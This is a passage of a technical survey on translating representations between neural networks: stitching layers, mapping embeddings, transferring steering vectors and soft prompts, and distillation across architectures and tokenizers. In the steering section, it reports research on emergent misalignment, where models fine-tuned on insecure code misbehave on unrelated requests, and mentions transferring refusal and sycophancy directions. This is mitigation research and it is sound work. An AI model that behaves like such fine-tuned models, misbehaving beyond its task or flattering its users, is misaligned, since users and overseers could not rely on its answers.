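When the translation was trained on the task, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. In one ResNet, feeding the last block's output back into the layers after the first block did not reduce accuracy, although the two blocks' vectors have different functions. Feeding the first block's output into the layers after the last block kept only 40% of the accuracy.

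Balogh and Jelasity suspected that T was producing vectors that don't normally occur in the receiver, like (500, −40) in the example above. They trained a separate detector for each layer to recognise unusual vectors. In most cases it could distinguish the task-trained stitch's vectors from the receiver's own, and in the last-to-first stitch it did so perfectly. It could sometimes distinguish them even when T joined a layer to itself and had started as the identity map. Direct matching mostly produced normal vectors when it worked and low accuracy when it didn't, so they recommend it as the better measure. They still accept a failed task-trained stitch as evidence that two representations differ. Smith and colleagues are more cautious, because training may have missed a good map.

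Direct matching doesn't solve the whole problem. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a front network on CIFAR-10 images with one added pixel whose colour gave away the class. On ordinary images without the pixel, it did barely better than guessing. Yet when they stitched it into the deep layers of a normal classifier, it reproduced most of that classifier's outputs, whether they used direct matching, task training or one of the intermediate objectives.

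Their stricter test uses pairs of images that A can't tell apart:

1. Take a training image and record A's vector for it at the stitch.
2. Start from random noise and adjust the pixels until A's vector for the noise is almost the same.
3. Fit T on these artificial images, with B's own response to each one as the target.
4. Measure how well the stitched network agrees with B on ordinary test images.

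If A relies only on the pixel, its artificial images don't need to contain anything except the pixel's effect. B relies on features of animals and vehicles, which these images lack, so it responds more or less arbitrarily. T then has nothing consistent to learn, and in the test, agreement with B fell to chance. If both networks use the same features, B should respond to the artificial image much as it does to the original, and the stitch still works.

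The stricter test also greatly reduced T's use of new cues that neither network had been trained on. Standard stitches had suggested that ordinary classifiers resemble those trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image, but the stricter test showed clear differences between the two kinds. It also showed the resistant networks agreeing with each other more. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true value of similarity to check any of these measures against, and they tested only image classifiers.

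### Classifiers for commercial embedding services

Gorbett and Jana used the simplest kind of stitch, which keeps only the last step of B. In their first experiment, with the commercial embeddings described earlier, that step is a linear classifier. Across five services and seven datasets, most losses were under four percentage points. In a typical case, sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, a classifier built for OpenAI's vectors scored 98.7% with Cohere's translated vectors, compared with 98.9% with OpenAI's own.

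The biggest loss they list is on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other. Using Qwen's vectors in OpenAI's classifier lowered accuracy from 87.9% to 61.3%. The 87.9% baseline is probably a mistake in the table, because it also appears for a different vendor's classifier, and elsewhere they give 62.4% for OpenAI's own accuracy on MNLI. Without the two rows that share this baseline, the largest loss is 8.2 points, for Gemini's vectors in Cohere's classifier.

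The map preserved the classifier's answers better than its confidence. Gorbett and Jana tested whether the classifier was less confident on texts from an unrelated dataset, scoring this from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance. On the question-type task, the map raised the score from 0.74 to 0.92 for one pair of services and lowered it from 0.95 to 0.80 for another. Someone who uses confidence to reject unfamiliar inputs would have to set the threshold again.

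They had fitted these maps on texts from the same task. When they fitted them only on Wikipedia articles and film reviews, accuracy dropped much further. The ranges below cover three pairs of services.

| Accuracy (%) | Question types | Encyclopedia topics | News topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier with its own embeddings | 95–97 | 99 | 92–93 |
| Map fitted on unrelated text | 58–66 | 54–80 | 71–86 |
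| The same, plus 128 texts from the task | 81–87 | 94–97 | 88–89 |
| New classifier trained on those 128 texts | 78–83 | 78–93 | 87 |

Losses of up to 46 points don't support Gorbett and Jana's conclusion that the relation between two services is largely independent of the task. Adding 128 texts from the task recovers most of the loss. If those texts have labels, though, training a new classifier on them does nearly as well for news and question types.

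### One language model's states and another's output head

The second experiment replaces the classifier with a language model's prediction head. At each step, the source model processes the text so far, the map translates the source model's last hidden state, and the receiver's head produces the next token. Gorbett and Jana fitted each map by ridge regression on 4,000 training texts, without using the receiver's output or retraining either model.

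They first tried 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. Everything in the table is accuracy in percent.

| Source → head | Source alone | Receiver alone | Stitched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3-8B | 70 | 58 | 68 |
| Llama-3-8B → Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 70 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Gemma-3-270M | 70 | 22 | 68 |
| Gemma-3-270M → Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 70 | 21 |
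| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.2-1B | 58 | 42 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-1B → Llama-3-8B | 42 | 58 | 36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B → Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 70 | 28 |

Mapping a strong model's states into a weak model's prediction head works much better than the reverse, but neither direction improves on the source model alone. Strong-to-weak stitches lose little compared with the source, although Llama-3-8B lost 9 points with Gemma's head. Weak-to-strong stitches lose up to 14 points. The usual comparison is with the receiver instead, and by that measure Qwen's states improve Gemma by 46 points. But Gemma contributes only its prediction head, and the source has already computed its answer by the last layer.

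Free text is harder, because the head has to choose among its whole vocabulary at every step and errors accumulate. An affine map on 4,096 coordinates can freely place at most 4,097 points, while these vocabularies mostly have over 100,000 tokens. Placing points freely, which undermines the stitching test on ten classes, therefore can't explain success here. Two language models scored the answers to 100 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. The table also shows how often the two tokenizers produce the same token at the same place in a text.

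| Source → head | Token match | Judges' score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3-8B | 0.93 | 4.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo → Apertus-8B | 1.00 | 4.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo → Qwen2.5-14B | 0.67 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → Mistral-Nemo | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B → Gemma-3-27B | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Mistral-7B | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B → Llama-3-8B | 1.00 | 1.8 |

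The best stitched pairs, including some that joined models from different developers, wrote coherent answers. But joining two large models produced text only about as good as that of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model with half a billion parameters, which scores 4.0. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3-8B score about 7 on their own. Human raters roughly agreed, giving good stitched pairs 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for good single models and 2.5 for small ones.

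Gorbett and Jana evaluated 34 model pairs. In the 23 where both models have at least four billion parameters, token match correlated with quality at r = 0.898. A plausible reason is that if the source splits "formula" into "form" and "ula" but the head produces "for", the source has to continue from a point where it would not normally stop. On MMLU, which requires only a single-letter answer, Qwen worked well even with Gemma's head.

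However, the correlation mostly reflects a gap between two groups of pairs. Among the eleven larger pairs that worked, it is only about 0.4. The choice of receiving model predicts success equally well. All eleven successes used the head of a Qwen, Llama or Apertus model, while all seven larger pairs listed as failures used a Gemma or Mistral head. Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Nemo have the same token match in both directions, yet only one direction works. So the receiving head seems to matter too, although Gorbett and Jana name the source's capacity as the limiting factor. Small sources do fail consistently, and none under two billion parameters scored above 1.9, even with an identical tokenizer.

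They also fitted maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at several depths. On the same kind of MMLU questions, accuracy was 0% at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the layers. One layer before the last, it was 67% from Qwen to Llama but 0% from Llama to Qwen. At the last layer, it was 70% from Qwen to Llama and 58% from Llama to Qwen. They conclude that the compatibility arises only in the last one or two layers and is not evidence of shared reasoning.

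One pair of models is too little evidence for this conclusion. The translated vectors from the middle layers also apparently went straight to the prediction head, skipping the receiver's remaining layers. A prediction head is trained on final hidden states, so even Llama's own middle-layer states might produce nonsense there. The reported fit doesn't settle the matter. Gorbett and Jana describe it as exact to machine precision at every depth, but an affine map with about 4,000 coordinates can't generally fit 1.55 million pairs exactly, so this figure probably measures the solver's accuracy. A proper test would run the translated states through the remaining layers, as Zhang and Xin did with two Pythia models. Their translated states also failed, which suggests that the problem in the middle layers is real, at least for small models.

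### Moving steering directions and features

Sometimes the aim is to transfer only a steering vector v, which changes a model's behaviour when added to or subtracted from its hidden states. The matrix of a fitted map can translate v.

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tested this on four small models from different developers. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated requests, for example by including code in answers to questions that have nothing to do with programming. Syed fine-tuned all four models on insecure code, took v as the average shift in the last layer's hidden states, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned models. The table shows the change in the number of answers containing code, out of 115, with a dash where there was no clear effect.

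| Model steered | Own direction | From Qwen | From Gemma | From Llama | From Ministral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −38 | | −43 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | −21 | – | | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −51 | −46 | −23 | | −13 |
| Ministral-3-3B | −38 | −25 | −20 | – | |

Six of the twelve transfers reduced the symptom, and Gemma's direction helped Qwen more than Qwen's own did. But for all six, a random direction or one at right angles to v, scaled to the same length, reduced it about as much. Within a single model, such directions had almost no effect on Qwen, Llama or Ministral. Syed concludes that the transferred directions influence behaviour but don't carry the specific property.

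One possible reason is that the translated vectors were much longer than the native ones, and adding a large enough vector in any direction disturbs a model. Syed also fitted the maps on hidden states from only 115 prompts, too few to determine them well in spaces with more than a thousand coordinates. The negative result doesn't show that steering can't transfer. When Kim and Han moved a refusal direction into Mistral with 300 anchors, random directions had almost no effect. Syed notes that an earlier transfer of sycophancy vectors between Llama and Qwen, by Jiralerspong and Bricken, lacked such controls, so its success is harder to interpret.

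Features from a sparse autoencoder can be moved in a similar way. The autoencoder turns a hidden state h into a list of feature strengths, f = relu(Wh + b), most of which are zero. It then rebuilds h as Df + c, where each column of D is one feature's direction. If M translates B's states into A's space and N translates back, A's autoencoder works on B with W, D and c replaced by WM, ND and Nc. If the translators are affine, their offsets must also be included in the fixed vectors. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* fits linear maps between language models of different sizes to transfer features, mainly to save computation. McCann's rotation, described earlier, also moved an autoencoder between copies of one small model. The first check is whether the transferred autoencoder rebuilds B's states well. A stricter check is to let B continue from the rebuilt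 states and compare its predictions with those it makes using an autoencoder trained on B.

### A protocol for testing a translator

The failures above suggest what a convincing test has to include:

1. **Separate data.** As with any fitted map, test on texts from a source that played no part in the fit or in the choice of layers and ridge penalty. If the inputs contain an obvious shortcut, such as a topic that gives away the label, include test examples where it points to the wrong answer.
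2. **A map of limited capacity.** Start with an affine map fitted to B's vectors. If only task training works, report this and check whether the translated vectors have lengths and coordinate values that B normally produces.
3. **An untrained sender.** Repeat the whole procedure with A's early layers at their random starting weights. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* uses a random sender to measure how much the map learns by itself. Shuffling the pairs before fitting is a second useful control.
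4. **B stitched to itself.** Fit the same kind of map from B's vectors to B's vectors, using as many examples. Any change in accuracy comes from the fitting procedure, not from a difference between the networks.
5. **B alone and A alone.** The comparison with B gives the stitching penalty. The comparison with A shows whether B's layers add anything, which matters most when only a prediction head remains.
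6. **The remaining layers of B.** A translated middle-layer state should pass through all of them. For text generation, let the stitched model write whole answers, because a high accuracy on single tokens can hide errors that accumulate.
7. **Random directions of equal length.** For steering, these show whether the direction matters or only the size of the push. B's own direction for the same property shows how much a perfect transfer could achieve.

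## Moving soft prompts from one language model to another

A soft prompt is a short list of vectors that a developer trains and places before a frozen language model's input text so that the model does a particular task. Its vectors are trained directly, whereas the translators described so far work on vectors that a network computed from some input. Moving a soft prompt to another model is a demanding test of translation because training fits the prompt to the first model's responses, and the translated prompt has to make the second model do the task.

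### How training produces a soft prompt

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, described the simplest version of the method:

1. Convert the input text X into token vectors as usual, and put k extra vectors, the prompt P, in front of them.
2. Run the frozen model and compute the loss, −log p(y | P, X), where y is the correct answer.
3. Trace the loss back through every layer to find out how it depends on each number in P. This is backpropagation.
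4. Change P slightly to reduce the loss, leave the model's weights alone, and repeat with other examples.

Their prompts usually had 100 vectors and were trained for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each. On T5-XXL, the largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, training only the prompt worked as well as training all the weights. Even a single vector gave good results at this size. A prompt of five vectors contains only 20,480 numbers.

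A hidden-state translator is trained on pairs of vectors that two models produce for the same text, but no text produces a soft prompt. The translator could instead be trained on the two models' input embeddings for the same words. It may still fail on soft prompts, because they need not be near any word's embedding. A map between final hidden states wouldn't help either, because those vectors differ in scale from input embeddings.

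There is also no single correct translation, since many different prompts work for the same task. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, trained several prompts for the same task on T5-XXL from different random starts. Their average cosine similarity was only 0.29. A translated prompt should therefore be judged by the receiving model's accuracy, not by its distance to a prompt trained on that model.

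### Why the nearest words mislead

A tempting shortcut is to replace each vector of the prompt with the nearest word and give those words to the new model. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words can describe a completely different task. They trained prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, with a penalty for moving away from an unrelated text:

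loss = task loss + γ ‖P − E‖² / k

Here E holds the token vectors of the unrelated text, and γ was 0.01. The 62 texts they tried were instructions for other tasks and random passages. One prompt sorted news items by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another prompt rated film reviews, and its nearest words were a line of program code. On each of the five tasks, the penalty lowered accuracy by at most 2.3% in relative terms. Prompts whose nearest words described the right task were no more accurate than the others.

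Khashabi and colleagues explain that a whole region of vectors shares the same nearest word, and the network's many layers can turn small differences within that region into very different behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger versions of GPT-2.

They built these prompts deliberately, so the result shows that this can happen but not that it usually does. Lester and colleagues found that the words nearest to an ordinary prompt vector often form a sensible group, such as "completely", "totally" and "altogether", and that the names of the classes often appear among them. The nearest words can therefore hint at the task, but they don't reliably describe it.

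Small translation errors can therefore matter a lot. Suppose a prompt vector is the vector for "science" plus a small offset, and the offset makes the model do the task. A translator whose typical error is larger than the offset will return a vector close to "science" in the new space, but that vector will no longer make the model do the task. Its cosine similarity with the ideal vector could still be very high.

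### Projectors trained on a task

Su and colleagues studied 17 tasks of six types. They first reused each prompt, unchanged, on other tasks with the same model. A prompt generally worked on other tasks of the same type, for example on another set of reviews, but often did no better than a random prompt on tasks of a different type.

To move prompts from RoBERTa-large to T5-XXL, they trained a projector, a small neural network that takes a whole RoBERTa prompt and returns a whole T5 prompt. They trained one version to reproduce the prompt that T5 had learned for the same task, and another to reduce T5's errors when it was given the projected prompt. The table gives T5's accuracy in percent with the second version. SNLI and QNLI are inference tasks like MNLI.

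| Task | Prompt trained on T5 | Random prompt | Projector trained on laptop reviews | Projector trained on MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laptop reviews | 76.6 | 19.8 | 80.3 | 19.8 |
| Restaurant reviews | 88.1 | 17.0 | 85.7 | 17.0 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 97.4 | 49.0 | 89.3 | 48.8 |
| MNLI | 90.5 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 89.8 |
| SNLI | 93.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 88.2 |
| QNLI | 95.2 | 49.3 | 50.7 | 82.7 |
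| Duplicate questions | 90.0 | 36.4 | 33.9 | 36.8 |

The first version worked on its training task and was close to chance on all the others. Su and colleagues connect this with their finding that the distance between prompts poorly predicts transfer. A simpler explanation is that the projector had too little data to determine a map between such large spaces, since it apparently learned from the prompts for just one task.

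The second version generalised to tasks of the same type, but it may not have been translating the prompts. A projector that ignored its input and always returned a good T5 prompt for laptop reviews would probably produce similar results, because T5's prompts for one kind of review tend to work on others. It would also fail on inference tasks, as the real projector did. The choice of source model made little difference either. With prompts from T5-base, a smaller model of the same family as the target, the projector trained on laptop reviews reached 86.2% on film reviews, slightly less than with prompts from RoBERTa. Giving the projector the RoBERTa prompt for a different task and checking whether T5's accuracy falls would settle the question.

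Projected prompts were also useful starting points for further training on T5. They reached the usual accuracy 20 times sooner than randomly initialized prompts on QNLI and 30 times sooner on SNLI. The MNLI projector also sped up training on film reviews 18-fold, even though its prompts performed at chance there before training, so at least part of the benefit doesn't come from knowledge of the task. On several tasks, starting from T5's own prompt for a similar task was even faster, with speedups of 30-fold on QNLI and 50-fold on SNLI.

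Su and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which prompts transfer between tasks. Their best measure compares the effects of two prompts on the model:

1. Feed each prompt to the model without any input text.
2. Note which neurons in the feed-forward parts of the last three layers are active at the position that produces the answer.
3. Write the active neurons as ones and the others as zeros, and take the cosine between the two lists.

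Neuron overlap predicted transfer much better than straight-line distance between the prompts, but only slightly better than the best measure based on their cosines. In RoBERTa-large, the rank correlation with transfer was 0.50 for overlap, 0.45 for the best cosine measure and 0.23 for the best distance measure. In T5-XXL, the figures were 0.37, 0.34 and 0.13. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) raised the correlation on its own tasks from 0.53 to 0.71 by counting only the neurons that matter for a task. All these results are for transfer within one model. The measure can't directly compare prompts from different models, because the models don't have the same neurons.

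### Searching for a prompt with the same relations to words

Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, avoided training on the target model by using relative coordinates, with shared vocabulary words as the anchors:

1. List the tokens that the models' vocabularies have in common. There were 17,230 of them.
2. Compute the cosines between a source prompt vector and the source model's vectors for these tokens. Keep the 8,192 highest and set the rest to zero.
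3. Start with a random vector in the target's space and adjust it by gradient descent until its cosines with the target's token vectors match this list as closely as possible.
4. After doing this for every vector in the prompt, rescale the results to the average and spread of the target's token vectors, because cosines carry no information about length.

The search uses only the two token tables. It needs no labelled examples and doesn't run the target model.

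Wu and colleagues tested this with prompts of five vectors on 41 kinds of factual question, such as a person's place of birth. The model had to pick the right word from its whole vocabulary, and random prompts scored 0%. The table gives accuracy in percent. A dash means the two models' vectors differ in width, so the prompt can't be used without translation.

| Source → target | Untranslated | Nearest words | Projector | Search | Hand-written prompt | Trained on target |
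| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base → RoBERTa-base | 0.1 | 10.9 | 14.4 | 17.7 | 20.5 | 46.2 |
| RoBERTa-base → BERT-base | 0.1 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 31.3 | 30.6 | 50.6 |
| BERT-base → BERT-large | – | 10.8 | 12.5 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 52.0 |
| RoBERTa-base → RoBERTa-large | – | 11.0 | 20.2 | 25.1 | 23.6 | 41.1 |
| RoBERTa-large → BERT-large | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 12.5 | 32.2 | 52.0 |

The search clearly transfers something, since untranslated prompts almost always fail. When Wu and colleagues encoded a BERT-base prompt and searched for it again in BERT-base, its score fell only from 50.6% to 49.8%. Most of the loss when prompts move between models therefore comes from differences between the models' embedding spaces rather than from the encoding.

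But the transferred prompts are hardly better than hand-written ones. In Wu and colleagues' own figures, prompts from the two base models beat the hand-written ones in only five of the ten transfers to other models, although the paper says that they surpass them. Prompts from the two large models never beat them. Wu and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to encode the same task, so its prompts contain more that is specific to that model. This fits the results of Khashabi and colleagues. Combining prompts from BERT-base and RoBERTa-base added one or two points on ALBERT, a third type of model.

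Unlike Su's projector, the one in this table is a small network that maps one vector at a time and was fitted on the token vectors of shared words. Its poor results don't show that fitted maps are generally worse than anchors. A nonlinear network can behave unpredictably away from the token vectors it was fitted on, and soft prompts may lie there. An affine map would also have been a stronger baseline.

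Results were better on easier tasks. On film reviews, a RoBERTa-base prompt scored 84.6% in RoBERTa-large, compared with 70.0% for a hand-written prompt and 90.9% for one trained on the target. Transfers involving text-generating models did worse. RoBERTa-base prompts scored about 14% on the factual questions in three sizes of GPT-2, where trained prompts scored 32–34%, and prompts from GPT-2 scored below 7% in BERT and below 1% in RoBERTa. Most of today's language models generate text, so these scores suggest that the method may work poorly with them.

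### Work since 2025

In *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that transfer is pointless if the large model with the transferred prompt does worse than the small model with the original one. BERT-base scored 50.6% with its own prompts, but BERT-large scored only 31.4% with the same prompts after Wu's method transferred them.

Their own method, POST, is for customers who don't want to show their data to the company that hosts the model. The company trains a small imitation of its large model (distillation) and gives it to the customer. The customer trains a soft prompt on the small model with private data and sends back only the prompt. The company then trains a new prompt for the large model on public texts, so that the two prompted models' predictions should match and each prompt should change its model's predictions in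 the same way. Wang and colleagues report that the transferred prompts significantly improve the large model. POST copies the prompt's effect instead of its coordinates, which makes sense if many different prompts have the same effect. It still requires backpropagation through the large model.

Simpler methods have failed even within one model family. *CoSPED* (2025) tried to move a prompt from GPT-Neo-1.3B to GPT-Neo-2.7B, which share a vocabulary, by rescaling the prompt's vectors and by replacing them with the nearest words. Neither method preserved what the prompt had learned. The nearest words to its 100 vectors were the first 100 entries of the vocabulary, in order. Training had probably started from those entries and moved them only slightly. If so, everything the prompt had learned was in the small offsets.

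The most encouraging recent result comes from *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (September 2026), which trained prompts of one to three vectors for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, to detect objects in specialised images such as medical scans. When these prompts were loaded unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the average detection score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 0.8 points higher than without a prompt. In the original model, prompts of this kind scored 14.2, compared with 11.3 for hand-written instructions.

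A gain of 0.8 is small, and the evidence for it is not strong. The main results are from single training runs, and scores varied by 20–28% between runs. The transferred prompts' position in the input was also chosen using the test images. Loading a prompt trained for a different kind of image would show whether the gain depends on the prompt's content. If it does, the likely reason is that the two Qwen models have similar token vectors, perhaps through shared ancestry. Comparing the vectors coordinate by coordinate could check this similarity.

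Researchers still generally treat a soft prompt as tied to its model. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026), which trained a model to turn soft prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into text, assumes that every base model would need its own translator. The recent successful transfers are between closely related models, either a model and one distilled from it or two generations from one developer. The same difficulty probably applies to other trained inputs, such as the vectors some systems use in place of a long document, if training fits them to a single model.

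### Retraining, transferring or writing the instruction in words

| Method | Labelled examples | Computation on the target model | Accuracy to expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written instruction | None | None | Below training on the target, but often as good as a prompt found by search |
| Search with shared words | Only for the source prompt | None, apart from its token table | From near zero to most of the gain from training |
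| Matching predictions, as in POST | Only for the source prompt | Training on public texts | Better than no prompt, for a distilled source |
| Transfer, then tune | For the source prompt and the target | Training, often with fewer steps | About the same as training from scratch |
| Training on the target | For the target | Training from scratch | Highest |

When the target's weights and some labelled examples are available, retraining is usually the best choice. It now takes little data and compute. The Qwen prompts needed only ten labelled images per domain and a handful of training runs on a single graphics card. A prompt that already works on the target for a similar task is a good starting point. A projector is rarely worth training, because that requires labelled data and backpropagation through the target, which is all that retraining needs. It could save time only if many similar prompts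 have to move between the same two models.

If the target model accepts only text, a soft prompt can still help to write the instruction. *Your Model Already Knows* asked the model, with its soft prompt in place, to describe the objects it was detecting, and condensed the answers into one instruction. The original model did about as well with this instruction as with the best one from an automatic search over wordings, which scored 12.5. Asking the model is more promising than looking up the words nearest to the soft prompt, because it relies on how the model responds to the prompt. Any other language model can also read the instruction, though the wording keeps only part of the soft prompt's advantage.

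Transferring the vectors themselves makes most sense when the labelled data can't leave its owner, as in POST, or no longer exists. In either case, the baseline is a written instruction, and a few labelled examples from the task are enough for a rough comparison.

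## Training one network to match another's features

POST could move soft prompts because the company had first distilled its large model into a small one. Retraining a network can make it more compatible with another than separately trained networks are, but how compatible it becomes depends on what it has to copy.

### Copying outputs and copying features

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the standard form, from Hinton and colleagues, the student copies the teacher's output probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature τ above 1 before computing the probabilities brings out what the teacher has learned about unlikely answers. If a teacher gives a photograph the scores 5 for "truck", 2 for "car" and −4 for "horse", the probabilities are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.0001. With τ = 4, they become 0.63, 0.30 and 0.07. The student minimises

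L = H(y, P_S) + λ H(P_T^τ, P_S^τ)

where H is the cross-entropy, y the correct label, P_S the student's probabilities, and P_T^τ and P_S^τ the softened probabilities of teacher and student.

This loss only weakly constrains the student's final hidden layer, and it constrains earlier layers even less. Nielsen and colleagues showed that networks with nearly equal outputs can have final hidden states that are far from linearly related.

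Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, added a loss on intermediate features, which they called hints. Let u(x) be the output of a middle layer of the teacher and v(x) the output of a middle layer of the student. The two usually differ in width, so a small trained layer r, the projector, maps the student's features to the teacher's size:

L_hint = ½ ‖u(x) − r(v(x))‖²

Training has two stages. The first trains r and the student's layers up to the middle one to reduce L_hint. The second drops r and trains the whole student on the teacher's outputs. On CIFAR-10, a deep, thin student with 2.5 million parameters reached 91.6% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for its 9-million-parameter teacher. The same deep design reached only 88.2% when trained without a teacher, with the labels supervising every layer.

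The projector translates from the student's space to the teacher's, but most feature-based methods discard it after training. *Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation* (2023) does too, and reports that placing the projector on the teacher's side works less well. Without it, even a student with a very low hint loss doesn't produce vectors in the teacher's coordinates. Anyone who wants to exchange vectors has to keep the projector and check that it still fits after the second stage, which no longer trains the student to match the teacher's features.

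### Why feature copying breaks between architectures

A projector can correct for width and rotation, but it can't supply information that the student hasn't computed yet. Three kinds of image network combine information in different orders. A convolutional network computes each feature from a small neighbourhood, so the area of the image that a feature depends on grows gradually from layer to layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them, starting in the first layer. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) such as MLP-Mixer also works on patches, but it alternates between mixing patches and mixing coordinates, using fixed matrices for both.

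*One-for-All* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used CKA to compare the layers of a convolutional network, a transformer and an MLP. Networks of the same kind had similar features at similar depths. The convolutional network's features resembled only those in the shallower layers of the transformer and the MLP, which also differed from each other. These differences were one reason Hao and colleagues avoided copying features directly, although a low CKA doesn't rule out a good affine map.

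Their method, OFA-KD, attaches extra branches to the student at four depths. Each branch turns the features at that depth into class scores, and training pushes these scores towards the teacher's final output. The loss also gives the correct class more weight when the teacher assigns it a high probability. The branches are removed after training. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the 27 pairs, including the two where feature copying failed worst.

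| Dataset | Teacher → student | Student alone | Features (FitNets) | Outputs | OFA-KD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | Swin-T (transformer) → ResNet18 (convolutional) | 69.8 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 71.9 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 (convolutional) → DeiT-T (transformer) | 72.2 | 75.8 | 75.1 | 76.6 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) → DeiT-T (transformer) | 72.2 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 74.4 |
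| CIFAR-100 | Swin-T (transformer) → ResNet18 (convolutional) | 74.0 | 78.9 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) → Swin-P (transformer) | 72.6 | 24.1 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) → ResMLP (MLP) | 66.6 | 45.5 | 72.3 | 81.2 |

OFA-KD beat the best of seven other methods in every pair, by 0.06 to 0.71 percentage points on ImageNet and by 0.28 to 8.0 on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet gains with ResNet50 as the teacher come from combining OFA-KD with FitNets. For ResNet50 and DeiT-T, OFA-KD alone reached 75.7%, slightly less than FitNets alone.

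Feature copying lowered the student's accuracy in nine of the 27 pairs, so the full results also don't support the view that it fails whenever the architectures differ. Six of the nine had ConvNeXt-T as the teacher, and accuracy fell in every pair that included it. Accuracy rose in all three pairs that included ResNet50, another convolutional network. The scale of a teacher's features may therefore matter as well as its architecture, since a squared error gives the largest coordinates the most weight.

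OFA-KD avoids the translation problem by requiring only that the student's middle layers contain the teacher's final answer in a form that a small branch can read. The training does not bring those layers closer to the teacher's middle layers.

Later methods for mixed pairs also tend to avoid direct copying. *Heterogeneous Complementary Distillation* (2025) combines the teacher's deep features with the student's intermediate ones. *UHKD* (2025) works with features in the frequency domain, and *You Don't Need Aligned Representations* (2026) with spaces of random prototypes. *Heterogeneous Asymmetric Contrastive Distillation* (2026) points out that outputs also differ by architecture, with transformer and MLP teachers giving much sharper probabilities than a convolutional one even when the scores are on a common scale. It trains the student to arrange samples relative to one another as the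 teacher does. Like the anchor methods described earlier, this leaves the coordinates free.

### Language models with different tokenizers

Copying outputs is simple for image classifiers because both networks choose from the same list of classes. *ACTD* (2026) explains that distillation between language models with different tokenizers typically requires matching both the positions in the text and the entries of the two vocabularies.

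One early method sorts both models' probabilities from highest to lowest and compares them rank by rank, ignoring which token each probability belongs to. If the teacher gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, a student that gives "invoice" 0.7 and "tax" 0.3 gets a perfect score. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) lists this weakness and those of other methods. For example, some supervise only the tokens in both vocabularies, which leaves the rest of the student's vocabulary without a training signal.

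Several methods look for a unit that both models share:

- **Chunks of text.** *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same stretch of text, however each one splits it. This even works when the student reads single bytes. The drawback is that each chunk yields one number, which carries no information about alternative continuations.
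- **Bytes.** *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) compares the models byte by byte. With models of one to eight billion parameters, it was competitive with more complicated methods and better on several benchmarks.
- **A table linking the vocabularies.** Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026), in *X-Token*, start from rules about how tokens are spelled and can refine the links during training. Their method had the highest average accuracy of the cross-tokenizer methods they compared in all four teacher–student settings, and adding complementary teachers gained another 1.3 points.
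- **One vocabulary.** *TokAlign* (2025) first gives both models the same vocabulary and then distils token by token, which worked significantly better than training the student on the teacher's written answers.

All these methods mainly match the student's outputs to the teacher's, though the chunk method can also distil hidden states. Dual-space distillation, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the hidden states throughout. One projector maps the student's final hidden states to the teacher's width and passes them through the teacher's prediction head. Another maps the teacher's states to the student's width and passes them through the student's head. In each space, both models' predictions cover the same vocabulary, so their probabilities are comparable. Different tokenizers still produce different numbers of hidden states, so an attention step computes a weighted mixture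 of the teacher's states for each position in the student's text. *DWA-KD* (2026) and *Dual-Space Knowledge Distillation with Key-Query Matching for Large Language Models* (2026) both build on this design.

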